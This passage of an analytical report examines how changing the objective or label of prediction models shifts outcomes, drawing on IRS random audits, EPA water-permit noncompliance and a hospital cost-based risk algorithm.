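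Pessimism would raise the regulator's chance of making the wrong choice from 64 to 96 per cent. If one of the two large firms is in violation, the plain estimate of harm is 10 and the regulator correctly switches. But the lower end of an exact 95 per cent interval for the violation rate is about 1.3 per cent, which gives a harm of 0.25, compared with about 0.4 at the lower end for small firms. A pessimistic regulator therefore stays with small firms unless both large firms are in violation. Pessimism protects an agency against a bad new rule, but it also makes the agency keep the old one where evidence is scarce.

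Researchers can avoid the problem by collecting data that can serve goals they have not chosen yet. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) tests an exploration method called ROVER on simulated navigation through rooms. Following Yarats and colleagues, the system first explores without any reward. Researchers then relabel the stored data with the reward for a particular task and train an offline algorithm on it. A rival method, CIC, spread its data more evenly, while ROVER collected more near the starting points. One of the two offline algorithms tended to benefit from the more even spread, which made it more stable in thinly covered regions, though ROVER's data remained competitive. Data from three other exploration methods supported later learning less well. Relabelling can thus work with data gathered to cover a wide range of situations.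 An agency's enforcement files usually come from the opposite process, in which staff tried to avoid cases that looked unproductive under the old objective.

### When relabelling does work

Relabelling is safest when the new rule would choose among cases much like those the agency examined under the old rule. If the legislature had told the regulator to look for serious violations among small firms, the 98 reports on small firms would have been a reasonable start. An analyst can check this before training a model by listing the cases the new rule would select and counting how many similar ones were examined under the old rule. Where the count is zero, the agency can limit the new rule to the part of the population it has data on, or treat the rest as unknown instead of accepting the model's estimate.

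Even with coverage, the old examinations must have recorded the new outcome, or enough detail to reconstruct it, with similar care for every kind of case. If an examiner stopped after finding one violation, the file is adequate for the old label but incomplete for the new one. The agency must also have recorded why it selected each case, or selected cases at random. A lottery with known odds is best because the analyst then knows *e*(*x*) and does not have to guess how inspectors chose cases.

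The outcome should have existed before the agency acted. If it came afterwards, the analyst needs comparable cases in which the agency did not act. People must also behave under the new rule roughly as they did under the old one, or the agency must have a credible estimate of how they will respond. Old data cannot guarantee either condition, because the new rule has not yet been in force, but an agency can introduce the change in stages and compare the early results with its predictions.

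A tax authority that selects returns at random, examines every line and records the amounts nearly meets all of these conditions except the last.

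## Tests on randomly selected tax returns

The audits in the IRS's National Research Program (NRP) come close to this ideal. The IRS selects returns at random and examines each one almost line by line. The sample is stratified, meaning that the IRS draws separately from different groups of filers, and each return is weighted by the number of returns it represents. The program is small, covering between about 13,500 and 15,500 returns a year from 2010 to 2014. It supplied about 2 per cent of all audits for tax year 2014. The rest were operational audits, which the IRS mostly opens because something suggests an error.

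Random selection removes gaps in coverage and hidden reasons for choosing a case, two of the obstacles to relabelling. The files also record what the examiner found on each part of the return, so researchers can label the same audit in several ways, for example by whether it uncovered any sizeable error, by the total tax it uncovered, or by the part of that total that came from tax credits. They can then rank the sampled returns under a new selection rule, take those at the top and add up the weighted adjustments already on file.

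### Whether a return is wrong, or by how much

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) ran this test with about 71,900 NRP audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the remaining quarter. Each model could select 0.644 per cent of returns for audit, the average audit rate in those years, which is about 1.125 million audits a year.

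The researchers compared classification models, which predict the probability that a return understates tax by more than $200, with regression models, which predict the amount. For classification, they used linear discriminant analysis and a random forest. Linear discriminant analysis adds up the items on a return using fixed weights, much like the IRS's historical method. A random forest averages many decision trees and can detect more complicated patterns. For regression, they used another random forest. As a benchmark, they calculated what audits would find if an "oracle" with perfect information selected the returns with the largest errors.

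| Model | Ranks returns by | Tax found ($ billion a year) | No-change rate | Examiners' time ($ billion a year) | Tax found per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Probability of an error | 6.07 | 12.8% | 0.21 | $5,400 |
| Random forest classifier | Probability of an error | 3.05 | 3.5% | 0.08 | $2,700 |
| Random forest regression | Predicted amount | 10.22 | 23.3% | 0.50 | $9,100 |
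| Oracle | True amount | 29.40 | 0% | 0.33 | $26,100 |

The last column divides the tax found by 1.125 million audits. Of the three real models, the random forest classifier has the lowest no-change rate but finds the least money. Regression finds more than three times as much, but nearly one in four of its audits leads to no substantial adjustment.

A classifier learns from a yes-or-no label, so an error of $300 counts as much as one of $300,000. The budget covers only the very top of the ranking, where the classifier puts the returns that are almost certain to contain an error. These errors tend to be predictable and fairly small. High-income returns contain errors more often, and larger ones on average, but Black and colleagues suggest that their errors are harder to predict, so few of these returns get a probability close to 100 per cent. The more flexible classifier is better at finding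 near-certain cases, so it selects fewer of the returns with large errors. Its list has almost no overlap with the oracle's, compared with 9 per cent for linear discriminant analysis and 23 per cent for regression.

Among the few returns with the highest predicted probability of an error, that probability is a poor proxy for the amount of the error. An analyst looking at averages across income groups could easily have missed this conflict, because errors tend to become both more frequent and larger as income rises.

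The dollar figures are less precise than they look. The test data contain about 18,000 returns, and 0.644 per cent of that is only about 116. The number of returns behind each estimate depends on the sampling weights, but a few very large adjustments could still move the totals. The main contrast, between classification and regression, is more secure because a second flexible method, gradient boosting, gave similar results. With that method, classification yielded $4.05 billion with a 4.2 per cent no-change rate, while regression yielded $10.20 billion with a 20.0 per cent no-change rate.

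### Which income groups the models select

In 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except people with incomes near $1 million. Black and colleagues tested whether better prediction would correct this. The random forest classifier did not, as it concentrated audits on lower-middle and middle incomes and selected nobody from the top fifth. Linear discriminant analysis produced audit rates that rose roughly with income, which suggests that the actual concentration on low earners came from other parts of the IRS's process. Regression also produced audit rates that rose with income, and these closely followed the oracle's.

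The researchers also tried keeping the classifier's objective and adding fairness constraints. Training it to audit all income groups at the same rate reduced the tax found to $2.75 billion. Training it to give non-compliant people in every group the same chance of an audit reduced the figure to $0.69 billion, with a no-change rate of 12.4 per cent. A simpler rule, that audit rates must not fall as income rises, reduced the tax found by only about $50 million. But the program met that rule by auditing every income decile from the fourth upwards at the same rate, the minimum the rule allowed for the richest groups. Predicting the amount of unpaid tax instead of the probability of non-compliance moved audits further up the income scale and also raised revenue.

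Whether audit rates should rise with income is a separate question. On this, Black and colleagues appeal to vertical equity, the principle that people in different circumstances should receive appropriately different treatment. They acknowledge that a full analysis would have to weigh the burden on taxpayers, deterrence, and each group's tax rates and penalties.

### Maximising the return on audit cost

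All the results above assume a fixed number of audits. If the agency's budget is fixed in dollars instead, the cost of each audit also matters, and an audit in the highest income group can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. Black and colleagues estimated costs from examiners' hours and pay in past operational audits, set a budget of $125 million, and ranked returns by predicted gain per dollar of cost. This method selected almost entirely low-income filers, whichever model made the predictions. The pattern resembled the IRS's actual audits in 2014.

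Regression also lost its advantage when the researchers ranked returns by predicted amount alone and stopped when the $125 million ran out. It found $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the random forest classifier. Regression found less because the audits it chose cost about $440 on average, compared with about $70 for the classifier's (see the table), so the same money paid for far fewer of them.

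Ranking by gain per dollar appeared to find between $18.8 billion and $21.1 billion, more than any real model found with a fixed number of audits. This is probably too optimistic, because the estimate combines gains from line-by-line research audits with the costs of ordinary audits, many of which are letters about one or two items. A cheap letter asking where a child lives will not uncover everything a full examination would.

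The low cost is also partly a result of policy. The IRS audits most low-income filers by post and treats a failure to reply as non-compliance. Black and colleagues cite a study of postal audits of one tax credit for low earners, in which up to 75 per cent of cases were ruled non-compliant because the filer did not reply, the letter could not be delivered or the reply was insufficient. Such audits raise revenue cheaply whether or not the filer was entitled to the money.

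### The case for the no-change rate

Avoiding audits of compliant people is a policy goal in its own right, and the no-change rate measures it fairly directly, although the experiment could be read as showing that the rate is a bad proxy for revenue. Audits burden honest filers most when they have low incomes, because the IRS usually withholds their refunds until the audit ends. Audits can also discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for. Sahadi (2026), in *What are your chances of being audited*, describes fewer no-change audits as one of the benefits that AI is supposed to bring to tax enforcement.

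In the table, moving from the random forest classifier to regression adds about 223,000 no-change audits a year and $7.2 billion in tax found, or roughly $32,000 for each additional no-change audit. The data cannot settle whether that trade is worthwhile. Someone who thinks an unnecessary audit does a few hundred dollars' worth of harm would easily accept it, while someone who thinks the state should not investigate honest people to raise money might refuse it however much tax was found.

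The rate is still a crude measure of burden, because a short letter counts the same as a long examination, and a filer with an accountant counts the same as one who needs the refund for rent. Filers with accountants are more common under regression, though high-income audits can also be more extensive.

The way the IRS calculates the rate is a more serious problem. According to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the IRS counts an audit as a "change" when the taxpayer does not reply or sends insufficient documents. An eligible parent who never opens the letter therefore raises the rate. IRS officials told GAO that, in their own research, Black taxpayers were less likely than others to respond. The division that audits credit claims uses past results to plan new audits, so GAO warns that it could end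 up selecting the kinds of filer who do not reply instead of those who have made errors. This would be a feedback loop like those in predictive policing.

The IRS agreed to calculate three versions of the rate: the existing one, one that excludes all of these default cases, and one that excludes only the cases in which the taxpayer did not respond. The second and third would better measure how often the agency troubles compliant people, but they would not measure whether the people it did not select for audit were compliant.

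### Overclaimed credits or total unreported tax

The second major study of these data concerns race and the earned income tax credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so the IRS pays out any amount that exceeds the tax a person owes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues examined about 148 million returns for tax year 2014. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

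The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each filer's probability of being Black, *b*, from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method averages audit rates using *b* and 1 − *b* as weights. The second fits a straight line relating audits to *b* and takes its slope as the gap. Let *Y* be 1 if the IRS audited the filer and *B* be 1 if the filer is Black. If *D* is the true gap, the two methods give, in large samples,

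D₁ = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

D₂ = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

The first estimate is too low if Black filers face more audits than other filers with the same *b*. The second is too high if, among people of the same race, those with a higher *b* face more audits, perhaps because they live in poorer neighbourhoods. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers tested the conditions by matching tax returns to about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records that include race, and both held. The estimates were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, when the overall audit rate was about 0.5 per cent.

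Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the EITC. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00 per cent of Black claimants and 1.04 per cent of other claimants. Black claimants faced more audits than others who underreported similar amounts of tax, so differences in underreporting did not explain this. Deliberate selection by race is unlikely, because a largely automated system chose the returns and race was not among its inputs.

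Elzayn and colleagues then used the NRP audits of claimants to test the effect of the choice of objective. They trained one model to predict overclaimed refundable credits, which is close to the stated purpose of the IRS's main selection program, and another to predict total underreported tax from any source. Each model selected 1.45 per cent of claimants, about the actual audit rate.

| | Predicting overclaimed credits | Predicting total underreported tax |
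|---|---|---|
| Audit rate, Black claimants | 2.84% | 0.45% |
| Audit rate, other claimants | 1.09% | 1.71% |
| Average underreported tax per selected return | $5,952 | $10,164 |
| Average overclaimed credit per selected return | $5,144 | $2,174 |
| Returns with any underreporting | 89.1% | 90.2% |
| Returns with an error about a dependant | 33.1% | 3.6% |
| Returns underreporting business income | 31.4% | 83.9% |

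Changing the objective reverses the racial gap. The first model's audit rates are close to the real ones, which supports the view that the focus on credits caused much of the disparity. Credits depend heavily on children, and Black claimants' returns more often broke the rules on who may claim a child. Elzayn and colleagues think that lower marriage rates contribute to this, because someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child often cannot claim that child. The largest total errors, by contrast, came from people who had substantial business income but reported so little of it that they appeared to qualify for the credit. These people were disproportionately not Black.

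The two models select returns with errors at almost the same rate, so an agency that monitored only the no-change rate would see hardly any difference between them.

The objective explains only part of the disparity. Selecting returns using the true amount of every overclaimed credit would result in audits of 2.31 per cent of Black claimants and 1.23 per cent of others, a smaller gap than the real one. Prediction errors may explain some of the rest. For example, the IRS has said that fathers' Social Security numbers are missing more often for Black and Hispanic children, which makes a valid claim harder to confirm.

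Audits would also cost much more under the new objective. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. The share of audits involving such income would rise from 3 to 93 per cent, so the average cost per audit would rise from $33 to about $345. Spending an extra $312 to find another $4,200 is good value if the IRS gets the money to pay for it. If the budget is fixed, the IRS finds about $150 in overclaimed credits for each dollar it spends under the old objective, but about $29 in total underreported tax under the new one. Black and colleagues found the same conflict between income groups.

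### What the simulations leave out

These rules were only simulated, and no taxpayer was audited under them. The simulations assume that filers behave as they did between 2010 and 2014, but some business owners would presumably report more income, or hide it differently, once the IRS began to concentrate on them. The sums are the amounts that examiners proposed, and Elzayn and colleagues note that theirs do not account for appeals or for debts that the IRS never collects.

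Neither study measures deterrence. Black and colleagues leave open whether an agency that targeted large errors would have to keep auditing small ones to discourage them. If many people made small false claims because they no longer feared an audit, the loss could offset some of the gain from regression. This cannot be determined from the NRP files, which record only what each audit found.

NRP audits also understate evasion at the top of the income distribution, according to work by Guyton and colleagues that both studies cite. A wealthy filer who successfully hid income from the examiner appears in the data as compliant, and a model trained on those data will learn not to select similar filers. The advantage of auditing high incomes could therefore be larger than Black and colleagues' figures suggest, provided that the IRS has examiners who can find the hidden income. The problem matters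 less for Elzayn and colleagues, who tested their objectives on EITC claimants.

The two studies have consistent findings, but they are not independent. They use the same NRP audits, and Elzayn, Goldin and Ho worked on both.

### What the IRS changed

A working-paper version of Elzayn and colleagues' study appeared in January 2023, and the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, acknowledged the racial disparity that May. In a letter to the Senate quoted in LA Focus News' *Report finds Blacks audited three to five times more*, he said the agency was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims", which was essentially the change the study had simulated. According to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*, he later said the IRS had sharply reduced the number of EITC audits and changed the criteria for choosing them.

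*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the responsible division started 183,607 EITC audits in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 a year later, a fall of 53 per cent. Over the same period, its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. Fewer EITC audits should narrow the overall racial gap in audit rates, measured in percentage points, because most of the gap came from those audits. But if the selection rule stays the same, Black claimants would still be about three times as likely as other claimants to be audited.

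The IRS also changed the rule. For returns processed from 2024, it introduced a new scoring model within the Dependent Database, its existing system for checking credit claims. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) calls the changes promising but says the subcommittee had not been able to assess them thoroughly. GAO reports that the IRS judged its pilot of a new scoring model by the revenue it gained, whereas it had judged the old system mainly by the no-change rate.

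The agency also planned two pilots of machine learning. One would compete with the Dependent Database in finding invalid credit claims of all kinds, and the IRS expected to start it in fiscal year 2025. The other began in August 2024 and looks for false business expenses among people who claim the EITC or other refundable credits. TIGTA describes this second pilot as a test of Elzayn and colleagues' finding, but it covers only part of the change they simulated, because it is limited to postal audits of expenses. Most of the errors their total-tax model selected involved underreported business income, and Elzayn and colleagues note that postal audits are better suited to claimed deductions than to unreported income.

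TIGTA found that the IRS had set no target for reducing the disparity and had postponed its analysis until most of the audits were finished. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. Neither TIGTA nor GAO reports a measured effect of the new models on the racial gap, so their accounts do not show whether the simulated reversal happened in real audits.

The more expensive objective has since become harder to adopt. Sahadi reports that just over a quarter of the IRS's tax examiners and revenue agents left or lost their jobs in 2025, and that AI might increase the use of postal audits in particular. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The IRS also remains under pressure to police credits. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last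 year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the estimated share of refundable tax credits paid improperly rose from 21.9 per cent in 2024 to 26.5 per cent in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. This gives officials a reason to return to the old objective, although it does not establish that the cut in audits caused the rise. In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) still described audits as falling overwhelmingly on those two groups, with middle-income earners the least likely to face one.

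## Re-analysis of ordinary administrative records: water pollution and health care

An agency without random audits has to test a new objective on its routine records. Two studies did this, one with records on water-pollution permits and the other with records on hospital patients. Both sets of records included outcomes for far more cases than anyone had selected for attention, because facilities report their own discharges and hospitals record illnesses as they treat people.

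### A target that counted missing reports as well as pollution

Under the Clean Water Act, the main American law on surface-water pollution, a facility needs a permit to discharge from a pipe into a river or lake. The permit sets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen and lead. The facility tests its own discharges and typically reports the results every month. States run most of the system and pass the reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

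In 2019 the EPA set out to halve the rate of what it calls significant noncompliance by the end of fiscal year 2022. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2021) gives two baselines for 2018: 29.4 per cent of facilities were in significant noncompliance at some point in the year, and the quarterly rate was 20.3 per cent.

A facility can reach this status by exceeding the limit for one pollutant by any amount in four of the past six months, or by a wide margin in two of them (40 per cent for conventional pollutants such as nitrogen, 20 per cent for toxic ones such as most metals). But it can also reach it by failing to file a report within 30 days of the due date, whatever it discharged. The table uses counts for fiscal year 2018 from *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* (Benami, Whitaker and colleagues, 2021).

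| | Individual permits, major facilities | Individual permits, minor facilities | General permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing report | 472 | 4,057 | 10,110 |
| Excess discharge | 503 | 2,480 | 953 |
| Other significant violation | 172 | 829 | 92 |
| No significant violation | 2,472 | 17,316 | 26,649 |
| All facilities | 3,619 | 24,682 | 37,804 |

The EPA's target applied only to individual permits, which a state writes for a single facility. Among facilities with these permits, missing reports account for 53 per cent of significant violators and excess discharges for 35 per cent. If every missing report had been filed and shown discharges within the limits, the rate of significant violation would have fallen from 30.1 to 14.1 per cent, enough to meet the target with no change in what entered the water.

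Benami and colleagues raise the same possibility but add that many people believe missing reports conceal other problems, including excess discharges. Some reports are missing through no fault of the facility. GAO explains that if a state forwards a report with a code that the EPA's database does not recognise, the database rejects the report and flags the facility for failing to submit it.

Counting missing reports makes sense, since otherwise a polluter could stay off the list by sending nothing. But including them makes the violation rate a poor measure of pollution, and a fall in the rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of violation fell.

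### Which facilities counted

Earlier reporting to the EPA had covered mainly major facilities, such as municipal treatment plants that handle more than a million gallons a day. The new initiative added minor facilities, which increased the total nearly eightfold. It left out general permits, each of which covers many similar dischargers, because states did not yet have to forward those dischargers' reports.

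Whether a facility holds an individual or a general permit often depends on the state it is in. Benami and colleagues found that 42 per cent of sewage treatment works had general permits, and that neighbouring states such as Virginia and North Carolina chose different permit types for the same kind of plant. The two types had broadly similar discharge limits.

These choices affected which communities the initiative would protect. The average share of minority residents near a facility was 30 per cent for major facilities, 17 per cent for minor ones and 24 per cent for those with general permits. Adding the minor facilities lowered the average for covered facilities from 30 to about 19 per cent. Including those with general permits as well would have raised it to about 22 per cent. This shift can occur without a model, and a fairness check on a model's scores would not detect it if the excluded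 facilities were missing from the data.

There are some arguments against including general permits. More than half of them cover stormwater, where heavy rain can cause violations that operators can do little to prevent. Only 3 per cent of general permits had significant excess discharges, compared with 10.5 per cent of individual ones. But Benami and colleagues attribute much of that difference to missing reports, since an excess discharge goes undetected when the operator doesn't submit a report.

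### Predicting a violation or its size

The EPA had asked several academic groups, including Benami and colleagues' laboratory at Stanford, how machine learning could help it find likely violators. The researchers built two random forests with the same 27 inputs, such as past discharges, past violations, location and industry. They used records from fiscal years 2015 to 2019 to predict outcomes for October to December 2019. Their final sample contained 40,594 individual and general permits, all with relevant discharge reports.

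The classification model predicted the probability of significant noncompliance through excess discharge, using a simplified definition that matched the EPA's own records in 92 per cent of cases. The regression model predicted how far a facility would exceed its limits. To combine different pollutants, the researchers divided each percentage by the margin that counts as serious and added up the results:

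*E* = Σ *pᵢ*/40 + Σ *pⱼ*/20

Here *pᵢ* is the percentage by which a facility exceeds its limit for a conventional pollutant, and *pⱼ* is the same for a toxic one. A plant that is 80 per cent over for nitrogen and 30 per cent over for lead scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

Each model then selected 1,392 permits, half the number expected to be in violation. Of the classifier's choices, 97 per cent were significant violators, compared with 87 per cent of regression's. Total overage across pollutants averaged 116 for the classifier's choices and 210 for regression's. An agency that switched to regression would find about 140 fewer violators, but the permits it selected would on average be much further over their limits.

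As in the tax simulations, classification favoured near-certain violations over large ones. The conflict is milder here, as the two models agreed on about half of their choices. One likely reason is that they selected about the top 3.4 per cent of permits, whereas the tax models selected only the top 0.644 per cent of returns.

Switching to regression also changed where the selected facilities were. The average minority share nearby rose from 16.7 to 19 per cent, and the population density from about 400 to nearly 700 people per square mile. Local incomes did not differ detectably. When Benami and colleagues selected facilities using true outcomes instead of predictions, the minority share differed by about 4 percentage points, so imperfect prediction roughly halved the effect of changing the objective.

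### Problems with the new label

A few facilities account for most of the amounts over the limit. Among the individual permits in violation that reported nitrogen, the half closest to the limit contributed only 1.8 per cent of the total percentage over the limit, while a single permit contributed 40 per cent. If the 40 per cent figure is right, visiting that one plant could matter more than visiting hundreds of others.

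An extremely high reported value might also be a typing error. Officials told GAO that the EPA's estimate of how much pollution violators had discharged above their limits was unreliable because a small set of facilities had reported figures with very large errors. Benami and colleagues deleted values known to be error codes, but this would not have removed a figure with a misplaced decimal point. Such an error would add at most one violation to a classifier's data, but it could put a facility at the top of a regression model's list.

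Their regression model predicted extreme values poorly. Its root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 240, not far below the 288 from guessing the average for every permit. Without the most extreme 3 per cent of cases, the error fell to 117. The classifier was more dependable, ranking a randomly chosen violator above a randomly chosen non-violator about 93 per cent of the time.

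The percentage by which a plant exceeds its limit measures neither the amount of pollution nor the harm it does. Suppose a small plant with a limit of 100 kilograms a day is 300 per cent over, and a large plant with a limit of 10,000 kilograms a day is 10 per cent over. The small plant ranks far higher, although it discharges 300 excess kilograms a day and the large plant discharges 1,000. Benami and colleagues acknowledge that they treat equal percentages as equally serious within each category of pollutant, which in effect assumes that whoever set the limits understood the damage. Their result shows that the choice between counting violations and measuring their size changes which plants get attention, but not that regression would prevent more harm.

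### The rate fell, but did pollution?

In November 2022 the EPA announced that it had beaten its target. The rate had fallen from 20.3 to 9.0 per cent, and roughly 4,000 fewer facilities had significant violations (EPA, 2022). The rate for fiscal year 2023 was 9.3 per cent, according to the EPA's web page about the programme, *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*.

Some of this improvement may have come from better paperwork. GAO found that in February 2021 only about 71 per cent of the facilities that had to report were sending their data successfully and had their limits on file. By the end of fiscal year 2022, the EPA had complete data for 44,015 of about 46,000 individual permits. It leaves permits with insufficient data out of the rate, so repairing the records changed which facilities the rate covered. The number of violators also fell by 4,000, which suggests that a larger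 denominator does not fully explain the improvement, but obtaining missing reports would reduce the number of violators too.

Better data help because a regulator cannot act on an excess discharge it does not know about, but they do not measure how much cleaner the water became. The EPA credits enforcement cases concluded over three years with reducing illegal discharges by 23.7 million pounds. This figure covers only those cases, not all the facilities that left the list. It is probably also a forecast, because GAO notes that the pounds of pollution the EPA reports as reduced through civil enforcement are the reduction it anticipates over one year.

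GAO criticised the initiative in 2021 for having no measure of water quality or pollution avoided, and recommended that the EPA develop one. According to the recommendations section of GAO's *Clean Water Act* web page, the EPA replied that from January 2023 it would track the average amount discharged above permit limits, beginning with data for 2021 and 2022. GAO put the quarterly rate at still 16.4 per cent at the end of fiscal year 2020, so 2021 and 2022 cover most of the reported fall. But the series would have no figure for 2018, the target's baseline year. In December 2024 GAO still rated the recommendation only partially addressed. By then the EPA had added results to its website, including the number of permits with complete data.

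The published figures therefore do not show whether pollution fell by half, by a little or not at all. The initiative also aimed to deal promptly with the worst violators, and the EPA drew up a list of 1,600 high-priority facilities. If that effort succeeded, discharges could have fallen faster than the noncompliance rate.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The second study examined a private company's product, though some government agencies develop and use similar algorithms. American hospitals and insurers buy software that picks out patients for "high-risk care management", which offers people with complex illnesses extra nursing support and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of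 populations*, obtained the scores that one widely used product had given to patients at a large academic hospital.

The policy goal was to enrol the people who would benefit most. The hospital and its supplier assumed that these were the people with the greatest health needs, and the software used future medical cost as a proxy for need. It predicted each patient's total spending from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor for consideration.

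The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other clinical measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

The software nevertheless predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons include practical barriers to getting care, distrust and unequal treatment by doctors. A more accurate cost model would have reproduced the same disparity, because it arose from the difference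 between cost and need.

Cost was a defensible choice because sicker people generally cost more, insurers record spending carefully, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. But even an insurer interested only in savings would want to know which costs the programme could avoid. Such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care. Someone with a large, unavoidable bill for planned treatment may be a worse candidate than someone with a smaller bill for repeated emergency visits.

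### What changing the label achieved

The study's most quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers calculated this by replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally healthy, rather than by retraining the model. They could do this because they knew how many chronic conditions each patient had in the year covered by the software's predictions. A real model would have to forecast that number, so the figure is a better guide to the size of the problem than to the gain to expect from a new label.

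The researchers also trained new models with different labels and took their findings to the manufacturer. *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. According to the trade publication HealthExec, retraining on both health and cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

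The measure of bias was the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients compared with White patients with the same score, according to *Research Insights*, a summary from the health-policy foundation NIHCM. The retrained model had an advantage on this test because its new label also included the number of chronic conditions. A stronger test would measure whether the gaps in blood pressure and blood sugar shrank as well. Even so, a reduction this large is good evidence that the choice of label had caused most of the disparity.

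### Who produces the label, and for whom

Relabelling was possible because the hospital had diagnoses and test results for patients both in and outside the programme. If nurses had recorded chronic conditions only for enrolled patients, the data would have covered mostly people with high predicted costs, and the researchers could not have found the sicker patients whom the cost score had missed.

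Enrolment could still have distorted the label by improving patients' health. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks that ruled out a large effect of this kind on that year's health measures. The hospital data was thus free of two of the main obstacles to relabelling, missing coverage and an outcome altered by the programme itself.

| Records | Who produces the label | Which cases have one | What may be missing |
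|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tax audits | Tax examiners | Returns the agency chose to audit | Errors on all other returns |
| Random tax audits | Tax examiners | A representative sample | Income that examiners fail to find |
| Discharge reports | The regulated facility | Facilities that file reports | Unreported or misreported discharges |
| Hospital records | Doctors and laboratories | Patients who receive care | Illnesses that nobody has diagnosed |

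When a label comes from an agency's own checks, a mistaken low score tends to go uncorrected because nobody examines the case. Discharge reports and hospital records do not depend in this way on which cases the agency checks. If a model wrongly scores a patient as healthy, her doctor may still diagnose diabetes, and the next model can be trained on that diagnosis. An agency without random audits might therefore do better to look for an outcome already recorded for nearly everyone than to relabel its own inspection files.

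A label can be inaccurate even when the records behind it have wide coverage. A facility that reports its own discharges has an interest in the result. When GAO questioned the quality of the discharge data, the EPA replied that there was little evidence that the data misrepresented actual discharges. GAO, which had recommended checking a random sample, answered that the EPA had no statistical evidence of the data's quality either.

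The hospital's labels came from people with less to gain, but doctors can record conditions only in patients who come to see them. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.31 against 4.94) and more emergency visits. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the number of chronic conditions would understate their needs for much the same reason that cost did, and the true disparity would be larger than the study found. The study's data also included no one without insurance.

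### What a new objective would do to behaviour

Neither study put its new selection rule into force, so neither observed how anyone would react to it. Facilities in the water data were operating under the existing definition of significant noncompliance. Under it, a plant that exceeds its nitrogen limit by 45 per cent in two months out of six can leave the list by cutting the excess to just below 40 per cent, while a plant that is 400 per cent over stays on the list even if it halves its excess. If the EPA ranked facilities by the size of the excess instead, the second plant would have more reason to improve and the first might have less. Records from 2015 to 2019 cannot show which response would be larger.

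A new objective might also change how facilities report. Benami and colleagues' sample included only permits with reported discharges, so a facility that reported none would not appear in a ranking built the same way. An agency using such a ranking would need to keep a separate penalty for missing reports, or its heaviest polluters would have a reason to stop filing.

Patients are less likely to change their behaviour to influence a score, since few could add a chronic condition to their record at will. But clinics could influence scores by recording diagnoses more thoroughly once those diagnoses helped patients secure a place in the programme. Some of the extra diagnoses would be genuine illnesses that doctors had previously left off the record, and including them would make the new label more accurate. Others might be doubtful or trivial, and the hospital's data from 2013 to 2015 do not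 show the likely mix.

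## Randomised trials: does the predicted quantity track the benefit of acting?

In the health-care study, counting chronic conditions instead of costs brought the label closer to patients' needs, but the patients with the greatest need may not benefit most. Extra nursing support may do little for a very ill patient but keep a moderately ill one out of hospital. Similarly, the random tax audits do not show how an audit changed the taxpayer's later returns.

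In a randomised trial, the agency acts on a randomly chosen group of eligible cases and leaves the rest alone. The difference between the two groups' later outcomes estimates the average effect of acting. With enough cases, analysts can also estimate the effect for different kinds of people and check whether those with the highest predicted risk benefit most.

### Risk and effect can give opposite rankings

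Suppose an employment office can offer a job-search course to one of three groups of jobseekers (the figures are invented).

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of work after a year, without the course | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Out of work after a year, with the course | 78% | 54% | 15% |
| Extra people in work per 100 places | 2 | 6 | 15 |

A model that predicts long unemployment ranks A first and C last, while ranking by the effect of the course gives the reverse order. Even if the model predicts risk perfectly, an office that uses it will gain 2 jobs from 100 course places when it could have gained 15.

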